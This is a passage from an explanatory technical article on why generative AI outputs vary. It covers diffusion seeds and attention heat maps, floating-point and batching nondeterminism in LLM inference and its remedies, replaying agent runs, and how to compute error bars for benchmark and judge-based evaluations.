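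In a test of text-to-image models, Zhang and colleagues gave four early versions of Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" and the same 1,000 grids of starting noise, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.4. Versions 1.3 and 1.4, which both continued from version 1.2 and trained on the same images, matched 63% of the time. Versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 matched one another less than 21% of the time, although they also descend from one another. With different noise, the match rate was close to zero. An old seed can therefore sometimes produce a similar picture in a new version, but a user who wants the old picture back will need the old weights.

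### Which word affected which part of the picture

Reproducing a picture does not explain why it looks as it does. A common explanation is a heat map that links each word of the prompt to a region of the image. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) computes such maps from cross-attention, the part of the network through which the prompt affects the image. At every denoising step, the network calculates a weight between 0 and 1 for each word and each patch of the half-finished image. The higher the weight, the more information the patch takes in from that word.

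Each layer makes this calculation several times in parallel, in units known as heads. For word k, DAAM enlarges all the weight maps F_k to the size of the picture and adds them up:

D_k(x, y) = Σ F_k(x, y), summed over all steps, layers and heads

To turn the heat map into an outline, the software keeps every point that reaches a set fraction of the map's highest value. A fraction of 0.4 worked best.

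Tang and colleagues outlined the objects in 200 generated images by hand and compared their outlines with DAAM's outlines. The score was the area two outlines share, divided by the area they cover together. On realistic prompts and common objects, DAAM averaged 64.8%. Marking the whole image scored 20.4%, and systems trained to outline objects scored between 78.6% and 84.0%. In a second test, people rated DAAM's maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives close to "good" on a five-point scale, and its maps for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

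Both tests mainly measure plausibility. If the map for "monkey" covers the monkey, the network has associated the word with that region, but the match doesn't prove that the word caused the monkey to appear there. Tang and colleagues say the ratings are meant to show that the maps are plausible. More recent methods have mostly improved the outlines. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) gets sharper maps from newer transformer-based generators such as Flux by using the output of the attention layers, and its main evidence is again a test of how well the maps outline objects.

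Changing a word gives more direct evidence of its effect. Tang and colleagues took the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and replaced "rusty" with "metallic" and then "wooden", keeping the attention maps fixed to preserve the layout. The shed changed along with the shovel, becoming grey and then wooden. The heat map for "rusty" had spread well beyond the shovel, so in this case it correctly indicated the word's wider effect. However, the evidence consists of a few such examples, which do not establish how often a word's influence stops at the edges of its heat map.

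Even an accurate map describes only one run, because DAAM adds up weights that the network computed from a particular series of half-finished images, and those images depend on the noise. With Tang and colleagues' prompt "monkey with hat walking", one seed might put the monkey on the left, with the map for "hat" above its head, while another might put it on the right, and the map would move with it. A third might produce no hat at all, but the outlining rule would still mark some region because the map for "hat" would still have a highest value. A scattered map can be a sign of this kind of failure. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that a word's map normally settles on a compact area early in the process, and that maps which spread out or keep shifting tend to go with poor images.

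To measure how much the word "hat" raises the chance of a hat, which none of these maps shows, researchers need to generate images from many seeds, with and without the word. If 180 out of 200 images have a hat when the prompt includes the word and 4 out of 200 have one when it doesn't, the word raises the chance from about 2% to about 90%. Averaging heat maps over the 200 seeds would show only where the network tends to direct the word. Using the same seeds for both sets makes the comparison more precise, but it doesn't isolate the region that the word affects, because even minor changes to the input can produce a significantly different image, as Tang and colleagues found.

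## Why the same request can give different answers without random sampling

Small numerical differences inside a language model can also change its output, even if the prompt stays the same and the software makes no random draws. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, using greedy decoding and generating 1,000 tokens each time. If the logits had been the same in every run, all the texts would have been identical. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

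The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Later differences brought the total to 80 versions.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of the numbers in a neural network in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a calculator keeps only three. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. So floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c).

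Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format precise to between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the exact total of 1.0043 is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so it rounds up. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each sum rounds back to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

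Higher precision makes these errors smaller but does not eliminate them. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers at high precision in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the true total is zero. A network adds thousands of products to compute a single number in one layer, so the order of addition has many chances to change the result.

### From server load to a different word

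Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that divide arithmetic among many small processors. A server handles several requests together as a batch to use the GPUs efficiently. Requests join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size depends on how busy the server is and can change many times during one answer.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how this affects a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the batch contains only one such sum, the GPU may split it between two processors to keep both busy, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch contains four sums, each processor can handle whole sums and add the numbers in sequence, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. With the three-digit calculator and the numbers 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, the first grouping gives 1,010 and the second gives 1,000. Other customers' requests affect only how the GPU divides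 the work, and no data passes between requests.

The error carries through the remaining layers and slightly changes the logits. Under greedy decoding, this affects the text only if the top tokens are close enough for the change to reverse their order. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the most probable next token in one run was "know", at 49.75%, followed by "have" at 43.91%. In another run, "have" was first at 46.65%, and "know" had 46.64%.

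Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured these shifts in probability for four models on several kinds of GPU, with batches of 2 to 16 requests. The shifts were significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller near 0 and 1. This follows from the softmax function. If a token's logit rises by a small amount δ and the others stay the same, its probability p rises by about

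p(1 − p)δ

With δ = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 rises by only 0.001.

The first changed token becomes part of the input for everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again on a server that batched them as they arrived, with each answer 512 tokens long. In the 80 cases they plot, the two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed throughout. After the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

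### Parallel threads or batch size

An older explanation is that the variation comes from the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel threads finish. If each thread uses an operation called an atomic add to add its result to a shared total as soon as the result is ready, the order of addition can change from run to run. Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order to thread scheduling, and Fu and colleagues also mention it as a cause.

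Thinking Machines Lab argues that parallel processing does not normally change the order of additions when a language model generates text. The lab multiplied the same two large matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time. Most GPU programs, called kernels, avoid atomic adds, whose order can vary between runs. They instead split a sum into fixed parts and combine them in a fixed order. Gond and colleagues agree that the kernels language models use to generate text contain no atomic adds. However, when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied only the first row of a matrix, the answer differed from the first row of the full multiplication. The result was repeatable for a given batch size, meaning the number of rows processed together, but changed when the batch size changed.

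The strongest evidence for this account is an experiment in which the researchers replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 Feynman texts then came out identical, although the GPUs were still working in parallel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on servers. In one test, 50 trials with a smaller model produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and only one with batch-invariant kernels.

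The older account applies to some operations. Thinking Machines Lab notes that atomic adds are common in one step of training, where avoiding them slows training. They may also occur in some extensions used when generating text. vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the documentation for another open-source serving program, describes a deterministic mode that computes sums for LoRA (a small set of extra weights that adapts a model) in a fixed order "instead of with atomics". Yuan and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish between the two accounts, because they compare different hardware and batch sizes, which can change the order of addition under either account.

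### Why reasoning models are more exposed

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models write long chains of thought before they answer. The table gives results for AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. The first three columns of numbers show the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. FP16 is a 16-bit format that is more precise than BF16. The last column shows the typical standard deviation in the length of answers to the same problem.

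| Model | Accuracy, BF16 | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Length in tokens, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 points corresponds to nearly three of the 30 problems. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, because more of the gains and losses cancel out in a larger test. The model still produced differing texts for more than 90% of the MATH500 problems in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

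Reasoning models vary more partly because their outputs are longer. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, a 500-token answer has a 95% chance of coming out unchanged, but a 20,000-token chain of thought has only about a 14% chance. The reasoning models in this experiment could write up to 32,768 tokens, and the others only 2,048. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most probable tokens were often almost tied in the reasoning models, so a smaller error was enough to change the choice.

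In BF16, probabilities generally varied more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on A100 GPUs than on L40S ones. Smaller batches also gave more variation than larger ones. These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model, and the study did not include models above 70 billion parameters.

Random sampling can hide the effect of rounding but does not remove it. When Yuan and colleagues averaged 64 sampled answers per AIME problem, the first model's score varied across configurations by 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. They attribute the unexpectedly larger variation in FP32 to the small number of problems.

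### Measuring the hidden randomness

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a single number for this variation. They ask what sampling temperature would make an ideal system, one with no numerical variation, as inconsistent as the real system is at temperature zero. The background temperature is the average of this value over the conditions in which the system runs:

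T_bg = E_I[T_n(I)]

Here I stands for the conditions (such as hardware, load and batch size), T_n(I) is the equivalent temperature under those conditions, and E_I is the average over those conditions.

Messina and Scotta had no ideal system to compare against, so they used a small model on their own equipment as a reference. It answered 200 questions 32 times each at a range of temperatures, with answers cut off at 32 tokens. For each question, they recorded the share of answers that matched the most common one. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano the same questions 100 times each at temperature zero, and found that the spread of its shares was most similar to that of the reference model at temperature 0.05. A second reference model gave 0.10, so they reported the average, 0.075. In a smaller test with 30 questions, the estimates were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and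 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Numerical variation resembles sampling at a very low temperature in that both affect the output mainly when tokens are nearly tied. At a temperature of 0.05, if only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 0.1, the less likely token has a 12% chance of being chosen. If the logits differ by 1, its chance is about two in a billion. But sampling makes a new draw every time, while numerical variation depends on server conditions such as how requests are batched, so a thousand runs with identical batches could all give the same text.

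The estimates are also rough. Those from the two reference models differed by a factor of two, and the 32-token limit leaves out most of the places where texts could diverge. The Feynman texts were identical for 102 tokens, so this test would have found no variation on that prompt. The zero for Claude Sonnet 4 therefore means only that its short answers to 30 questions did not vary. The method also requires a temperature of zero, which some newer commercial models do not accept.

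### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to process one request at a time, but this leaves much of the GPU idle. Batch-invariant kernels allow batching but prevent the GPU from choosing the fastest way to divide up each calculation. Tests of their cost have given very different results:

| Source | Measurement | Normal mode | Batch-invariant mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 short outputs | 26 seconds | 55 seconds at first, 42 with a better attention kernel |
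| LMSYS | Average time on three workloads, with the two faster attention kernels | 100% | 134% |
| Gond and colleagues | Output of a server with 11 requests | 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time for one generation step with 32 requests | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds |

The tests used different models, hardware and workloads. Both Gond and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also proposed their own alternatives, which look better when compared with a slow method. In Gond and colleagues' test, only one of the 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

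An alternative, LLM-42, first generates tokens with the normal, fast kernels. It then recomputes recent tokens in a batch of fixed shape, where the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the software discards everything after the last match and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Customers who do not need repeatable answers can skip the check.

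CoRun, a system by Zhao and colleagues, fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt separately, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy tokens during generation. This works because most standard kernels treat every position in a batch of a given size the same way. CoRun took 32.6 milliseconds for the generation step in the table, and over whole workloads it produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant systems.

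None of these methods guarantees the same output on a different machine. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee, for example, requires the same weights, settings, hardware, software and number of GPUs sharing the model. FP32 helps more when the hardware changes. Its rounding steps are about 65,000 times finer than those of BF16, so the change is much less likely to alter a token. Yuan and colleagues estimate that FP32 doubles both memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and its output texts differed on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

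Rerunning a request on the same busy server therefore mainly requires batch invariance, while comparing results from two laboratories is a stronger reason to use FP32. A few texts still differed in FP32, so reproducing an output exactly may also require the original type and number of GPUs.

### Deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang

Both serving programs now offer a deterministic mode, although users have to switch it on. In vLLM it is still a beta feature. vLLM's earlier instructions required recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs such as the H100, but the current version also supports older NVIDIA GPUs and some from AMD and Intel. The developers have tested it on several dozen models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. When several GPUs share a model, vLLM still restricts the sizes of some of the data they exchange, but all the tested models comply.

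Some weak evidence suggests that users should check the mode on their own system. In a student report, *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested vLLM's first implementation and found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant, though they did not try the model that the developers had used. A 2026 blog post, *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes one of vLLM's own tests, which failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4 GPUs with the mode switched on but passed on other hardware.

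The first version of SGLang's deterministic mode, released in September 2025, did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes instructions for one of these models. The mode also works at temperatures above zero, where users can change the seed to get different answers and reuse a seed to repeat an answer. With one of its three most common attention kernels, however, the mode cannot reuse stored calculations when several prompts begin with the same text. Reuse changes how many tokens the GPU processes together, so the kernel has to add numbers in the same order whether or not calculations are reused.

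These modes are for people who run a model themselves. Customers of a commercial service usually cannot switch on batch invariance or find out which other requests shared their batch.

### Expert routing, updates and changed context

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network scores sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this routing need not be random, but that it can interact with batching and with how a server balances its load. For example, if each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, other customers' tokens could fill a token's preferred expert. When two experts are nearly tied, a rounding error can also send the token to a different one and change the logits by much more than the original error. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, and it gave the same text 1,000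 times with batch-invariant kernels, so routing did not cause any separate variation in that experiment.

A provider can also replace the weights, lower the numerical precision or change the server software without changing the model's name. The customer may then get a different answer and be unable to tell whether the model has changed. Fu and colleagues describe earlier work that compares repeated outputs to detect when a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. In the Feynman experiment, one "New York City" after several "Queens" answers would be weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model gave that answer in 8 of 1,000 runs. If it appeared in 300 of the next 1,000, something would almost certainly have changed, although it might be the hardware or the typical load rather than the weights.

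The text that reaches the model may also have changed, for instance because the application ran a search and added a different document to the request.

### Replaying an agent's run

An agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as produce text. It runs in a loop, which Hydari and Iqbal write as

S_r → Y_r → A_r → O_r → S_{r+1}

In round r, S_r is everything the agent has available, including its goal, the conversation, its memory, its tools and the state of the outside world. The model generates a text, Y_r, from S_r. The software extracts an action, A_r, from the text and carries it out, which produces an observation, O_r, such as a database record. The observation becomes part of S_{r+1}.

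Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI support agent for a refund on a broken lamp. On Monday the agent looks up the order, checks the policy and issues the refund. On Thursday an engineer enters the same message as a test, and the agent passes the case to a human. Hydari and Iqbal divide the possible sources of such a difference into layers, which the table applies to this example.

| Layer | What might have differed on Thursday | What to fix or record |
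|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens | A random draw selected "escalate" instead of "look up" | Decoding settings and the state of the random number generator |
| Running the model | The server was busier, or the provider had updated the model | Model version, hardware, software, precision and batching, where the shop can control or find them out |
| Building the context | The search found a different paragraph of the refund policy | The complete text sent to the model, including hidden instructions, memory, retrieved documents and the list of tools |
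| Reading and controlling actions | A new rule rejected the refund, or a timeout led to a different step | Versions of the software and its rules, each action it read from the text, and all checks, retries and timeouts |
| Tools and the outside world | The database now showed that the shop had already paid | Every tool call and its result, the time, and a copy of the relevant data |
| Business process | Staff had changed how they handle such cases | The final outcome and the human decisions that led to it |

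A seed covers only the first of these layers.

With a full record, the engineer can test the layers separately, starting by comparing the text that the model received on the two days. If the text differs, the cause lies at least partly in how the agent built the context or in an earlier tool result. If the text is the same but the model's output differs, the cause is how the tokens were chosen or how the model was run. The engineer can also feed Monday's saved output into the current software. If the software now reads a different action from that output or blocks the refund, the software's rules have changed. This test doesn't require the model, so it works even if the provider has withdrawn the old version.

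The replay also needs a substitute for the real tools, or it might pay the customer twice. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recorded results, simulated tools or copies of the data. Recorded results work only if the agent repeats its original actions. If the agent looked up only the order on Monday but requests the customer's purchase history in Thursday's replay, the recording contains no result for that request. The engineer then needs a working copy of the database as it was on Monday.

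Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixed settings for diagnosing faults, but many runs for measuring how the live system behaves.

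## How sampling variance affects measurements of a model

Researchers usually measure a language model with a benchmark, which is a set of questions and a rule for marking the answers. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. A second run could give a different score because the software may sample different answers. The score could also have been different if the benchmark's designers had picked other questions of the same kind.

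### The variance of a benchmark score

Suppose that the designers pick N questions at random from a large pool, and that the model answers each one K times. Let p(x) be the chance that it answers question x correctly. The average mark on a question then varies for two reasons:

- Some questions are harder than others, so p(x) depends on which question the designers picked. This is the data variance, Var_x[p(x)].
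- Each answer to a given question is right with probability p(x) and wrong otherwise, which gives a variance of p(x)(1 − p(x)). The average of this over all questions is the prediction variance, E_x[p(x)(1 − p(x))]. Averaging K independent answers divides it by K.

The two parts add up, and averaging over N questions divides the total by N:

Var(score) = (Var_x[p(x)] + E_x[p(x)(1 − p(x))] / K) / N

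The square root of this variance is the standard error. On a large enough test, about 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the model's true average over the whole pool.

For example, a test might have 100 questions drawn from a pool where the model's chance of answering correctly is 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the other half. The model's true average is 60%. Every p(x) is 0.3 away from this average, so the data variance is 0.3² = 0.09. The prediction variance is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 2 = 0.15. The last column below leaves out the data variance, which is correct if only these 100 questions matter.

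| Answers per question | Standard error, whole pool | Standard error, these 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |
| 10 | 3.2 points | 1.2 points |
| Unlimited | 3.0 points | 0 |

Repeating the same 100 questions can give a very precise estimate of how the model does on them, but it can't show whether another 100 would have been easier. With 1,000 answers in total, asking 1,000 different questions once each gives a standard error of 1.5 points, less than half the standard error from asking 100 questions ten times each.

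Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a driving test with published questions as an example where only performance on that fixed set of questions matters. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a more general ability, so their error bars should include the data variance, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang criticises running a benchmark several times and reporting only the spread between runs, because every run uses the same questions.

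### Comparing two models on the same questions

People often want to know which of two models is better, and this needs less data if both models answer the same questions. For models A and B, the variance of the difference on a question is

Var[A − B] = Var[A] + Var[B] − 2 Cov[A, B]

The covariance, Cov[A, B], is large when the two models tend to score low on the same questions. A paired comparison, which subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then removes much of the data variance.

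Suppose that a second model is 5 points better on every question in the earlier example, with chances of 0.95 and 0.35. If the two models answer different sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is 6.8 points with one answer per question and 4.6 with ten. If they answer the same set, question difficulty cancels out completely, and the standard errors fall to 5.4 and 1.7 points. With ten answers per question, the true difference of 5 points is about one standard error when the sets are different and almost three when they are the same.

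Real models don't match this closely, but the gain can still be large. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculated how big a difference between two typical models must be to reach the usual 5% level of statistical significance:

| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 8 points |
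| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2 to 4 points |

Wang then measured both kinds of variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. In paired comparisons at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. Which noise is larger depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Wang attributes the small data noise to current models learning from similar data by similar methods, which makes the same questions difficult for them.

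The total was regular enough to give a rule of thumb. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is roughly that of a single model's score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is now the overall accuracy. On a 500-question benchmark where two models score around 60%, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a gap of less than about 4.3 points could easily be chance. All of Wang's data come from tests scored on correctness, so other kinds of evaluation may behave differently.

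### How much repetition helped on a coding test

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the two parts for individual models. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. LeetCode's own judge marked all 15,840 answers. Most models ran at a temperature of 0.3.

They describe the most that repetition can achieve as a variance ceiling, the ratio of the variance with one run to the variance with unlimited runs:

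1 + E_x[p(x)(1 − p(x))] / Var_x[p(x)]

In the 100-question example, this ratio is 1 + 0.15/0.09 = 2.67, and unlimited repetition would make the error bars 39% shorter. On the LeetCode problems, the median ratio across models was only 1.34, which corresponds to error bars 14% shorter, and the highest was 1.71, which corresponds to 23%. Repetition would help less there because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs.

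This is consistent with Wang's result. Zhou and colleagues' ceiling applies to one model's score, which includes all of the data variance, whereas Wang's finding applies to differences between models, where pairing has removed much of that variance. The low temperature also reduced the prediction variance. Zhou and colleagues caution that their figures apply to one benchmark at one temperature, and that a test with more problems of medium difficulty would have a higher ceiling.

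Treating repeated answers as separate questions gives the wrong error bar. In the example with 100 questions and ten answers to each, pooling all 1,000 answers gives a standard error of 1.5 points. The correct figure is 3.2 points for the full set of questions the 100 were drawn from, and 1.2 points for those 100 alone. On the LeetCode data, pooling gave intervals that were about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide as they should be for the same problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to tell apart.

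New problems cost money to write and check, so some repetition can still be worthwhile. If adding a problem costs c_p and generating one answer costs c_g, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

K = √( (E_x[p(x)(1 − p(x))] / Var_x[p(x)]) × (c_p / c_g) )

answers per problem. On this benchmark, five answers would be the best choice if a new problem cost as much as 88 answers. Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs in any case, because nobody can separate prediction variance from data variance with only one.

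### Error bars on small tests

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation, which improves as the number of questions grows but can fail badly on a small test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using the interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, while Wang accepts it above about 100.

If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is √(1 × 0/20) = 0, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 100% to 100%. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 90% would get a perfect score about 12% of the time. With 19 correct answers, the interval runs from 85% to 105%. If the true accuracy is 95%, the 95% interval contains it only about 64% of the time, mainly because 36% of tests give a perfect score and therefore an interval with no width. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative,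 runs from 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers and from 76% to 99% for 19.

### Agents vary from run to run

An agent takes many steps, and repeated runs can diverge at any of them. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that supply the tools and run the agent's loop) and two temperature settings, one of them zero. Each of the 12 combinations attempted every task ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

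The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B with one scaffold averaged 23.9%, but single runs ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. With that standard deviation, two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues point out that developers often present gains of 2 or 3 points as progress based on one run of each agent.

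These figures cover only prediction variance, because every run used the same tasks. A score of 23.9% on 500 tasks has a total standard error of about 1.9 points. Prediction variance contributes a standard deviation of 1.4 points and, since variances add, the choice of tasks contributes about 1.3 points, so the two sources matter about equally here. This is a rough estimate, since a standard deviation computed from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter.

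Setting the temperature to zero did not make the agents' results steadier. Qwen3-32B with the same scaffold still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, and Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this variation to numerical effects in the software that runs the model. They also found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. A temperature of zero lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the scaffolds but made no significant difference for Devstral-2.

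An average score also does not show whether an agent solves the same tasks every time. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Pass@5 is more relevant to a programmer who can test five proposed fixes and keep one that works, and pass^5 to a company that lets the agent act unsupervised.

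*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation, which is the data variance divided by the sum of the data and prediction variances. A value of 1 means every rerun gives the same marks. The correlation is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375 in the 100-question example, and its median on Zhou and colleagues' LeetCode problems was 0.744.

### Stable averages and changing answers

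Two runs can have nearly the same score and still disagree on many questions. The answer to a question changes between right and wrong from one run to the next with probability 2p(x)(1 − p(x)). In the 100-question example, about 30 answers will change between right and wrong. The changes mostly cancel, so the scores typically differ by only about 5 points. If an employer screens applicants with a model, the number invited to interview could stay almost constant between runs while different people are selected.

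Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, studied this in diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually filling in hidden words over a series of steps. They varied settings such as the batch size and the numerical precision, and recorded the answers to each question. Their flip rate for a question is

1 − (share of settings that gave the most common answer)

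One question was what is likely where winds blow from the ocean to the shore. The model LLaDA answered "frequent hurricanes" in an 8-bit number format and "cold temperatures" in two 16-bit formats. Two of the three answers matched, so the flip rate is 1 − 2/3, or one third. The correct answer was "heavier rainfall", so all three answers were wrong and the change did not affect the accuracy score.

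On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, LLaDA's accuracy averaged 73.5% across number formats, with a standard deviation of only 0.06 points. Fang and colleagues compare this with a "sample-level" standard deviation of about 0.44. That is weak evidence that individual answers flipped between right and wrong, because scores of 0 and 1 that average 73.5% have a standard deviation of about 0.44 even if no answer ever changes. The flip rates and individual examples are better evidence. Average accuracy was unstable on HumanEval, where changing the number of generation steps gave a standard deviation of 12.6 points around an average of only 15.4%.

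### Prompt wording and the choice of judge

Many tests have no answer key, so researchers ask another language model to act as the judge. The result then depends on the judge and on the wording of its instructions as well as on the model under test. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the variance formula to include these choices. Leaving out the terms for combinations of factors, it becomes

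Var(score) ≈ σ²_questions / N + σ²_prompts / V + σ²_judges / M

for N questions, V versions of the prompt and M judges. Adding questions shrinks only the first term. If judges typically differ by 3 points, a study with one judge has an error of about 3 points from that source, even with a million questions. An error bar calculated from the questions alone will keep shrinking and become more and more misleading.

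Messing applied this to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe responses. Three judge models rated 141 responses from four other models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements specific to particular responses or prompts brought the judges' total share to 73%. Prompt wording on its own and repeating the same request each accounted for less than 0.5%. Three judges are a small sample, but their total share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one of them.

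Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Averaging over judges does not reveal which of them is right, and if they share a bias, the average will have it too. Checking for a shared bias requires human labels or questions with known answers.

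The sources of variance differ from test to test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. But Messing cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which prompt formatting alone moved accuracy by as much as 76 points on other tests. Messing recommends a small pilot study that varies each factor to find out which ones are worth averaging over.

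### Model outputs as research data

Economists and other social scientists also use language models to turn text into data. For example, they may have a model label company reports as positive or negative, then run a regression to estimate how the labels relate to share returns. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) use sentiment labels for corporate filings to illustrate how outputs vary, and trace how this variation affects regression results. They argue that researchers should treat such labels as draws from a distribution instead of fixed measurements.

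Random labelling errors can make a measured effect smaller than the true one. Suppose, for example, that half of all filings are truly positive and that returns are 2 points higher after a positive filing than after a negative one. If a model mislabels 10% of filings at random, 90% of the filings it labels positive are truly positive, as are 10% of those it labels negative. The measured difference in returns is then (0.9 − 0.1) × 2 = 1.6 points, a fifth less than the true difference. If the errors are independent between runs, a majority vote over five runs cuts the error rate to below 1% and raises the estimate to 1.97 points.

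Errors that depend on what the researcher is studying are worse, because repetition does not remove them. *Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out an econometric framework for using model outputs, writes the result of a regression that uses labels as the outcome as

β = β* + λ

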